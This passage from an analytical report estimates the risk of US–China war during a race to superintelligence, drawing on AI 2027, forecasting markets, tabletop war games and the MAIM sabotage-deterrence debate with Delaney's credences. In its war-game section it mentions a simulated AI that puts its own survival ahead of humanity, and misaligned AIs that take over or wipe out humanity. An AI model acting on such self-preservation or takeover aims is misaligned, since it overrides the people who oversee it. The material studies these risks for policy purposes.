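Those estimates are for a different event from a US–China war. In the race ending, AI kills nearly everyone without the two countries ever fighting. A war could make an AI takeover less likely for a while if it destroyed the factories that make advanced chips.

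*AI 2027* invited readers to write alternative scenarios. In one reply, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China cannot keep up with OpenBrain using old and smuggled chips, and invades Taiwan in late 2026. The AI 2027 team complained that the story stopped too early, and wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029 if a chip shortage prevented AGI in 2027. It seems to have had no objection to the invasion itself. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the separate possibility that a war over Taiwan starts before AI is advanced enough to cause one.

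On June 12, 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about the scenario's milestones, covering AI capabilities, the geopolitical race and government oversight. Metaculus lists 16 questions in the series. They can help show whether the world is following the scenario, but they don't measure the chance that reaching a milestone would lead to war.

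Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave one of the Chinese milestones, the nationalization of AI research, a 13% chance when 44 people had traded. The price had fallen to 9% by the time 60 had. With so few traders, neither price deserves much weight. If they were right, the Chinese government was unlikely to take the step that begins the race in the story, at least on the story's schedule. That is some reason to expect the dangerous period later, but weaker evidence that it will be less dangerous, because China could also race through private companies.

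Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes a question on whether the United States and China will sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The forecast was 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 50% by 2040, but it came from only two people. The question would also count a weak monitoring agreement signed when neither country felt threatened. The deal in the three-way claim has to be strong enough to stop a country that is about to lose from going to war, so the 26% chance of any treaty by 2030 cannot simply be used as d.

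## Tabletop exercises: how often simulated AI races end in war

A written scenario follows one path, or two if it has alternative endings, while a tabletop exercise can follow dozens because different players make different choices from the same starting position. Two groups have each run more than 30 games simulating a race to AGI, and both report that some led to war. The percentage of games that led to war depends on many things besides how dangerous a real race would be.

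### Three world wars in thirty games

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, also runs a game based on it. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people that starts in the scenario's April 2027. At that point, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen the AI's weights and can run its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

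In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of these games. Other players took the roles of the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one person represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from that project guided the session. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

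The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, and most runs ended with superintelligence. Every run included cyberattacks. China sometimes invaded Taiwan, and "in a few cases" the crisis grew into a full world war. The summary gives no counts, so estimating the percentage of runs that ended in world war requires guessing what "a few" means.

If "a few" means 3 games out of 30, the share is 10%. Thirty games are a small sample, so underlying rates from about 2% to about 27% fit the result reasonably well (a 95% interval). Thirty games would produce three or more world wars only 2.5% of the time at the lower rate, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time at the higher one. Other readings of "a few" move the range somewhat.

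| World wars in 30 games | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 1% to 22% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 5 | 17% | 6% to 35% |

Even these wide ranges are too narrow. The calculation assumes that the 30 games were independent and that each had the same chance of ending in war. But the organizers kept revising the game, and the same people guided many of the sessions, so similar habits of judgment probably pushed many games in the same direction. If the 30 games contain only as much information as ten independent ones, with one world war among the ten, the interval runs from less than 1% to about 45%.

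The 10% figure also includes only world wars, so it might leave out a week-long naval battle between the United States and China. The share of games with some direct fighting between them could therefore be higher.

### Why 10% is not a forecast

The organizers start in April 2027 because they consider it the last point at which their scenario is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. Every game therefore begins just before the dangerous period, after a successful theft and with the race already close. Someone who gives the real world a 30% chance of reaching such a position, and accepts a 10% chance of world war from there, would put the chance of a world war that begins this way at 3%.

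The players are not typical decision-makers. The project lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists among its past participants. People who choose to spend an afternoon simulating AGI probably take it more seriously than most officials do. Real leaders who dismiss superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues think some may, would have no reason to attack because of it. The game largely leaves out this possibility, which probably makes war look more likely than it is.

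Other features of the game make war look less likely. A misaligned AI can take over before the two countries have a chance to fight, and dice help decide how often that happens. If AI takeovers cut short 12 of the 30 games, for example, three world wars would be one in six of the remaining games. Changing the odds of misalignment would therefore change the number of wars even if every government behaved the same way. The game also leaves out any war that starts before April 2027.

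### Intelligence Rising and the side that is behind

Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford developed an older game, Intelligence Rising, and have described it in much more detail. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, October 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A revised version appeared under the same title in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

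Two of the four teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years, in which a team picks up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects on a tree of future AI technologies. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice, each team's budget, and its scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. "Radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI, is at the top of the tree. A team that reaches it usually rolls dice to find out whether its AI is safe.

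The result most relevant to the risk of war is that the country in second place may attack. According to the 2024 summary, races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the "loser" uses military action to stop the "winner" from deploying its AI. The journal version is milder. It reports that the runner-up attacked "in quite a few games", and its example is a Chinese cyber operation against Alphabet. Some of these attacks were therefore probably not acts of war in the ordinary sense, and neither version gives the number of attacks.

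In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized the factories of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. Losing those chips set Western companies back considerably, but events in Taiwan seldom determined who won. A few games ended with players using nuclear weapons. If "a few" means 3 of the 43, the share is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 19%, and the earlier reservations all apply.

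Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe how the games reached that point. When both governments left AI mostly to private companies, American companies tended to pull ahead and neglect safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. When the governments were more involved, a race often led to last-minute negotiations, which usually failed. Agreements to slow down or build the AI jointly were rare, and when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one cheated. This is a small-scale example of Fearon's commitment problem, though the players had only a few hours to build trust.

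A build-up of cyber power destabilized the games more than a build-up of conventional forces. The facilitators suggest this may be because cyber capabilities, unlike armies, can grow in secret. This explanation fits Debs and Monteiro's claim that preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

The games made the facilitators significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They expect a country that is behind to feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guarantees its autonomy. Their worry deserves some weight after almost 200 hours of play, but it isn't independent evidence. They acknowledge that the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They also filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory.

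### Where the wars in a game come from

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising that a reporter watched in Paris. An hour in, the American team stopped all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. His judgment is reasonable, but if facilitators think chip bans lead to invasions, games with chip bans will contain more invasions, whatever the Chinese government would really do.

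The rules of Intelligence Rising also matter, because they assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and they let governments win by accumulating military or cyber power. The Paris game ended in 2027, when one team deployed an AI without knowing whether it was safe and the AI wiped out humanity. The game's creators admitted to TIME that it is a flawed tool for prediction. Gruetzemacher wanted to give players a sense of how fast events could go wrong.

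Players in these games are poorly placed to make the most important decision, whether China attacks. Most players of Intelligence Rising came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. They add that players who perform a role confidently do not necessarily portray it accurately. How often China attacks in the games therefore partly reflects what educated Westerners believe about China.

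Players also know roughly when the game will end, and they won't have to live with the destruction or retaliation that would follow an attack in the last turn. Many of the conflicts in Intelligence Rising broke out near the end, perhaps partly for this reason. But on Katzke and Futerman's account, a real state losing the race would also have its last chance to act when superintelligence arrives. A game can't separate these two explanations, because superintelligence arrives at about the same time as the session ends.

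### Changing what the governments want

Players of the AI Futures Project's game have also tried versions with different assumptions. In one, the American government was more competent and much more worried about AI than the organizers expect, and it led an international agreement to pause. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it, and the humans won easily. A 2026 version called "Optimal China" instead made China that competent and worried, and had it treat American dominance in AI as being as unacceptable as human extinction. Everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

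China had little to bargain with in "Optimal China". The United States had more computing power and international influence, and had little reason to accept a deal unless it feared an AI takeover. At one point, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centers holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more valuable, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the computing power that remained. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

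One game isn't enough to estimate how often a determined China would fight. But in this one, strikes on data centers made the next target more tempting, a risk that arguments for preventive attack tend to leave out. A country that hoped to end the race with a limited attack might instead move the fighting to Taiwan.

Small changes to a player's aims can matter as much as changes in weapons, so results from games with different rules can't be pooled into a single rate of war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a war game with AI models as players. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, avoided war over a disputed border, although the designers had expected them to escalate. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two countries avoided war again. For the third run, instead of letting Red choose its own goals, they told it to settle the dispute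 on its own terms. An average of the three runs wouldn't describe any one scenario, because the designers changed the setup each time.

A better experiment would change one assumption and hold everything else constant, but it would need many games. Suppose organizers played 30 four-hour games with an ordinary China and 30 with a China determined to prevent American dominance, and 3 of the first group and 9 of the second ended in war. Those 60 games would not settle whether China's aims affect the chance of war, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 10% of the time even if those aims made no difference.

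### What players find tempting

Governments and research institutes mostly use these games to prepare people for decisions, which doesn't require measuring how often the games end in war. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders and others. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that American officials began role-playing the United States and China against each other in 2022 to explore how the two countries might act in an AI race. The details of those exercises are classified.

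In one of RAND's exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be military, but if real officials reason the same way, the chance of conflict depends partly on which definition of AGI their advisers use. Officials may also have little time to check whether the advantage is real.

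The games are also evidence against very confident claims. Players with no stake in any theory of preventive war repeatedly decided to attack a rival that was about to win, so the temptation is not just theoretical. Still, most of the AI Futures Project's games avoided a world war, even though they began with a close race and stolen weights. Anyone who thinks that such a race makes a great-power war nearly certain has to explain why most of these players avoided a world war, or why real leaders would fail to.

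## Mutual assured AI malfunction: sabotage as a deterrent

Cyberattacks occurred in every run of the AI Futures Project's game, yet most runs avoided a world war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, proposes using such sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that a government that expects sabotage has little reason to seek such dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the United States and the Soviet Union.

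### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that a rival racing to superintelligence will endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI, and can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. A government that finds both outcomes intolerable has reason to act before the project is finished, whichever one it thinks more likely. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They fear that a country could use one to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability.

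In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney separates two conclusions that this reasoning supports. The descriptive conclusion is that threats and acts of sabotage will stop the leading country from building superintelligence alone. The normative one is that governments should make a balance of this kind more stable, because it is the safest likely path. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the two, and a commenter who defends it agrees that it could have been clearer.

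The distinction between forecast and advice matters for any estimate of the chance of war. If the forecast is right, the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone takes the advice, so the advice should be judged only by the difference it makes. But if the two countries would otherwise have left each other's data centers alone, a government that follows the advice creates that danger.

### From espionage to strikes

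*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges attacks as an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, because a government has to know what its rival is doing. It is followed by covert operations to sabotage a model's training, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's version continues to nuclear weapons, though he thinks the extreme steps are far less likely than the mild ones. Starting with mild measures lets an attacker find out whether they are enough and gives the other side a chance to back down.

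In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such attacks are feasible today. The largest data centers give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Like Aschenbrenner, they think most AI companies have poor security, and they add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on AI.

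Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from growing into war. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that run consumer chatbots. Over time, they would supplement spying with inspections, some assisted by AI, and with ways to verify where chips are.

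MAIM also requires countries to leave their own projects vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney suggests that if the US government wants MAIM to work, it should not aim for the highest grade of cybersecurity, because a rival that can succeed with a cyberattack has less need of missiles. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted a complete lockdown of the American companies. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On this view, better security at American companies could make war more likely.

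### The odds the proposal needs

The chance of a war that grows out of sabotage is r × s × w, where r is the chance that a country races to superintelligence, s is the chance that a rival responds with sabotage, and w is the chance that the sabotage leads to war. For MAIM to work, s must be high, because an empty threat doesn't deter, and w must be low. If both are true and governments know it, r should fall. The figures below are illustrative.

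| Situation | r | s | w | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race without an agreed system of deterrence | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| The threat works and the measures contain the damage | 20% | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| States carry out the threat, but it deters few races | 80% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

In the last two rows, states would almost certainly carry out the threat of sabotage, but war is about eight times as likely in the third row. If w stays at 20%, raising s from 60% to 90% reduces the risk of war only if r falls below about 53%. Knowing that states would sabotage a racing rival is therefore not enough to tell whether MAIM makes war more or less likely.

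Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not appear to have put a number on s or w, and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja contains none. Their wording implies a high s. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects", and Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. But escalation can stop at a covert cyberattack, so this reveals little about w. A reader can infer only that they expect their measures to lower w. Delaney gives the descriptive argument as a whole about a 25% chance of being right.

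There is little sign yet that s is high in practice. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls and tried threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Covert sabotage might never become public, and defenders of MAIM can answer that nobody had started a recursion when he wrote. Mazarr observed in 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition with no sudden defeat. That makes Chinese sabotage less likely for now, but it also means the deterrent isn't yet working on anyone.

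### Mistaking a cloud service for a superweapon

MAIM depends on each government knowing roughly what the other is building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither is likely to know enough. Better algorithms are hard to detect from outside, and DeepSeek's success surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. At least a dozen American labs develop advanced models, some at several sites. Each government would also have a reason to spread false information that makes its program look weaker than it is.

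False alarms and missed detections affect the chance of war differently. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. The United States mistakes this for a race and activates its sabotage plans, and China retaliates. In another, American spies miss a powerful new design, nobody attacks, and China reaches superintelligence first. The missed detection makes war less likely at that moment, but if governments expect such mistakes, racing in secret becomes more attractive.

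False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a dangerous project in one year out of 20, and its opponent's spies detect such a project 90% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two in three alarms would then be false. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a country has less reason to hold back if it may be sabotaged anyway.

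Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say it does so in any race to superintelligence, not only under MAIM. They add that inspections would reduce the problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that both deterrence and racing raise the risk of escalation.

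The reply is right that governments would be poorly informed about each other's AI with or without MAIM. But a government that has already prepared an attack, and has a doctrine that justifies it, is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has never considered attacking. Arnold also points out that the AI tools for verification do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Until inspections are working, his objection is a reason to raise the estimated chance of war.

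*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the most important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". A leader who has never taken the threat seriously will race anyway, and may see the first act of sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

### Where the line is

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, good visibility, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They think it may also lack the other three. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country might approach superintelligence without taking any one step that seemed to justify an attack.

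Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these conditions are irrelevant because MAIM works by stopping a project in advance, whereas MAD threatens retaliation after an attack. A company that expects to lose its data center has reason to hesitate even if nobody ever proves who destroyed it. They propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They say most projections put months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

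Abecassis doubts that a recursion can serve as the line. The share of research done by AI grows smoothly, so a recursion may not begin on any particular day, and a government that waits for one is reacting as late as it can. He also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to force a rival to accept inspections, but the government making the threat needs inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed the line. He would draw the line much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to monitor, though this would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

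A few months may be enough time for a strike but too little for an escalation ladder. If a recursion takes six months and the rival discovers it after two, a four-step ladder allows about a month per step, including time to assess the damage and negotiate. A government under that pressure might start near the top, which would raise w. Abecassis's earlier line would give both sides more time, but they would have to enforce it against an ordinary industry, which would create many more occasions for dispute.

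Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague threats. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where that line is. The comparison is imperfect because a country would gain little by blacking out American cities but might gain permanent dominance by starting a recursion. Vague lines could make war more likely, because a country might cross one by accident and provoke an attack. They could also make it less likely, because the country's rival might never find a step serious enough to fight over. The race would then continue without a war over sabotage.

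### If the damage is only temporary

Even a well-timed attack may only delay a project. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a version of the model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, often cited as a great success, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows, both countries routinely sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, halt AI development.

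A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose sabotage defeats a race with probability q. Winning is worth G more than holding back, and failing costs L more than holding back. A government that goes by expected value will hold back only if

q > G / (G + L)

If the gain from winning is nine times the loss from failure, L, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter a race. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a more extreme version of this problem in an early response to the paper. A country loses its program whether it stops the program itself or suffers a successful attack. If those losses are equal, L is zero, and no attack with any chance of failing can deter a race.

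To make its threat work anyway, a government would have to increase L by threatening things the rival values other than its AI program. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. Punishment generally carries a higher risk of escalation. He acknowledges that governments dislike large gambles and might hold back even when the calculation favors racing, but fear of a rival could also make them accept risks they would normally refuse.

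Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined country. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose safer methods if others tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. In their view, the arrangement needs to last only "for some years", until verification is good enough for something more stable. If the country still refuses to negotiate, others will know its intentions and can consider "sober next steps".

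They do not say what those steps are, but by then sabotage and diplomacy have both failed, so the remaining options are mostly violent. This is the third row of the table. Temporary damage helps peace if the two governments use the delay to reach an agreement. Otherwise it leads to repeated attacks, each of which could start a war. Five attacks with a 5% risk each would carry a combined risk of about 23%.

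### A threat that could start the war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's main objection is that the threat of sabotage makes war more likely. Because nobody can tell when a rival's AI is about to become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and have its attack ready, in what they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that the threat is believable, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that no government should start a war on intelligence this uncertain.

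These two criticisms affect the estimate differently. If nobody believes the threat and nobody would carry it out, MAIM fails to prevent a race but causes few wars. War is more likely if a country wrongly thinks its rival is bluffing. Wildeford and Delaney list this as one way MAIM could break down, and Delaney adds that China's history of "final warnings" followed by little action makes the mistake easier.

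Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the threatened country can deter sabotage. In a 2018 policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that vague deterrence works. But if it does, the American threat may also protect American data centers, making China's threat to sabotage them harder to believe. The American threat lowers s and raises w, because it makes an attack less likely but more dangerous if it comes.

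In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that MAIM is aggressive. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defense. They expect international norms to adapt as officials understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could change, but MAIM depends on that happening before a crisis. Today most governments consider training an AI model normal and a missile strike on a data center outrageous, so an American president would be under great pressure to retaliate for one.

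The strongest point in MAIM's defense is that critics should compare MAIM with a race without it, not with peace. If China would attack a nearly finished superintelligence anyway, an agreed escalation ladder and a few years of talks would probably reduce the danger. Otherwise, the RAND objection is stronger, because MAIM would have led both governments to treat AI progress as a reason for war. Which case holds depends on MAIM's descriptive claim, and the argument for that claim rests mostly on assumptions about how rational states would behave.

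### Removing the temptation to strike

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, depends on takeoff being gradual, as he expects. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and keep investing in AI, so that it never feared falling decisively behind.

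Mazarr's proposal centers on resilience. Countries would hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disruption. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace lasted because neither side could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. He wants the same to be true of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

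In the earlier formula, Mazarr tries to lower s by making attacks less tempting and less likely to succeed, and he worries much less about r. He gives no probabilities either. He admits that promises alone cannot overcome the distrust between the two countries, and that leaders who expected a sudden leap to superintelligence might still attack. If they were right about the leap, well-protected American data centers would make Fearon's commitment problem worse, because China could no longer count on stopping the project later.

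The two strategies also conflict in practice. Mazarr wants countries to harden their data centers, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some hardening as a drastic escalation. If the United States dispersed its data centers on Mazarr's advice, Chinese leaders who believed in MAIM might think it was preparing to seek dominance, and strike before the dispersal was complete.

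## A numerical breakdown of the sabotage argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not estimate how likely China is to sabotage an American project, or how likely the United States is to give way. Delaney estimated both probabilities in the essay that separates MAIM's forecast from its advice. He published it on December 9, 2025, while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He reduces the forecast to three claims and gives each a credence, or subjective probability.

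1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
2. If China expects this, its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM describes what will happen. This is consistent with Wildeford and Delaney's argument eight months earlier, made without numbers, that mutual sabotage "probably won't work".

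### The reason behind each number

Delaney counts an outcome as losing nearly all power only if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. His 70% estimate rests mainly on the expectation that Chinese leaders will understand AI much better as its abilities and practical effects grow. He doesn't go higher because talk of a decisive strategic advantage may remain too speculative for the Chinese establishment. One reason he lists for Chinese leaders to feel safe is that dozens of their nuclear warheads might survive even if a superintelligence tried to disable them.

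Two readers who commented on Delaney's post disagreed with the 70% figure. One preferred 90%, because China would want to keep up with the United States whether or not it believed in a decisive advantage. The other thought 70% was too high, because aging party officials would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology executives could always assure them that China was only slightly behind.

Official Chinese statements expressed more alarm about AI during 2026. In September, Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China's minister of state security had listed danger to the political regime among six main risks from AI. In November, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, repeated the journal's warning about AI whose goals diverge from human ones. This gives Delaney's 70% some support,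 because he counts fear of an American superintelligence that escapes control as well as fear of one that obeys. But the article doesn't single out an American project, and it recommends international cooperation. It complains that a few rich countries dominate AI because developing countries are missing out.

Delaney's 60% for effective attacks reflects China's strong motive, since it could not trust an American promise to leave its government alone (the commitment problem). The estimate isn't higher because he thinks Chinese leaders might find it hard, psychologically and institutionally, to start attacking. When he wrote, physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behavior.

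In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the strikes unprecedented. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's data centers in the two countries were still offline in mid-September, so a cheap weapon can put a site out of action for six months. The strikes are a limited precedent for an attack by China, though, because Iran was already at war with the United States and hit buildings in the Gulf, not on American soil. Losing three sites there is also far from a six-month delay to American AI as a whole.

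Delaney puts the chance of American retreat at 60%, expecting that a determined China could do serious damage without using nuclear weapons and that the United States would very much want to avoid a major war. The retreat might look like a bargain, because a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, and a president could present the slowdown as a safety measure. The estimate is no higher because giving in might look weak and hawks might win the argument in Washington. A bargain became a little easier to imagine in November 2026, when President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. However, jacquesthibs points out that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

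### Four possible outcomes

The three credences divide the future into four branches.

| Branch | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

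The last two rows add up to 42%, the chance of effective attacks whatever the United States does next. Delaney publishes only the 25%, and the 17% is an inference from his credences.

On his definitions, the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months is 42%, because the attacks cause the delay whether or not the United States then gives way. He applies that description to the 25%, which also requires the United States to give way.

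The breakdown also has no branch for a threat that works without an attack. Delaney observes that American leaders might not race at all if they were sure that China would strike and that they would then have to yield. In that case MAIM would have succeeded completely, but the outcome would fall in the 28% row with the failures because no attack took place. The 25% figure may therefore understate how often MAIM would restrain the United States.

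### Why 17% is not a chance of war

Many outcomes in the 17% branch fall short of war. Cyberattacks, the mildest and most likely of the attacks Delaney lists, might be enough to cause the six-month delay. If the United States refused to back down, it might still avoid fighting by moving its AI work into hardened underground data centers or spreading it over many sites. The commenter who preferred 90% for Chinese fear gave American retreat 70%, but most of the other 30% reflected doubt about whether sabotage would slow the United States much. The commenter expected American hawks to settle for cyberattacks of their own, which are easier to justify than a war, and thought low-level mutual sabotage might continue for years.

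War could also come from the other three branches. A missile strike that destroyed one data center and delayed American AI by two months would fail Delaney's six-month test and belong in the 28% row, but it could easily start a war. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles do not seem able to deliver a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Even a limited attack on a data center might look like an attack on the armed forces, because important Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). In the 25% branch, the two countries might attack each other before the United States gives way.

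A war over Taiwan could begin in any of the four branches, including the one in which China does not fear superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war. The war could also come before any sabotage. Delaney remarks that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, so some of his 42% may come from cases in which the attacks happen during a war that started for another reason.

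Delaney gives no dates for these events and no probability that the United States will get close to building superintelligence alone. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that happening by 2035, and accepted his credences for what follows, would put the 17% branch at about 8%.

To calculate a probability of war from these branches, a reader has to assign each one a chance of war. Suppose a war over AI follows 25% of the time when the United States refuses to back down after effective attacks, 2% of the time when it backs down, and 5% of the time when China fears for its power but causes no six-month delay. The total is about 6% (0.042 + 0.005 + 0.014), and nearly a third of it comes from outside the 17% branch. The three assumed chances of war are invented, and Delaney's essay contains nothing that could replace them. He describes a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a limited war,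 and continued racing without a war as possible outcomes, but gives none of them a probability.

### How much the 17% depends on each credence

Judgments like these could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The table shows how the 17% changes when each credence is raised or lowered by that much. A higher chance of American retreat lowers the result, so the column of low results uses the higher credence for retreat.

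| Credence changed | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power (70%) | 12%, if the credence is 50% | 22%, if it is 90% |
| Attacks cause a six-month delay (60%) | 11%, if the credence is 40% | 22%, if it is 80% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 8%, if the credence is 80% | 25%, if it is 40% |
| All three | 4% | 43% |

Of the three probabilities, the chance that the United States backs down affects the result most. The calculation uses the 40% chance that it does not back down, so a 20-point change in that estimate changes the result by half. This probability is also the hardest to estimate, since no country has ever had to choose between a world war and giving up a decisive advantage.

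The range from 4% to 43% is too wide to show much more than that effective attacks without an American retreat are a real possibility but less likely than not.

### If China can guess how the United States will respond

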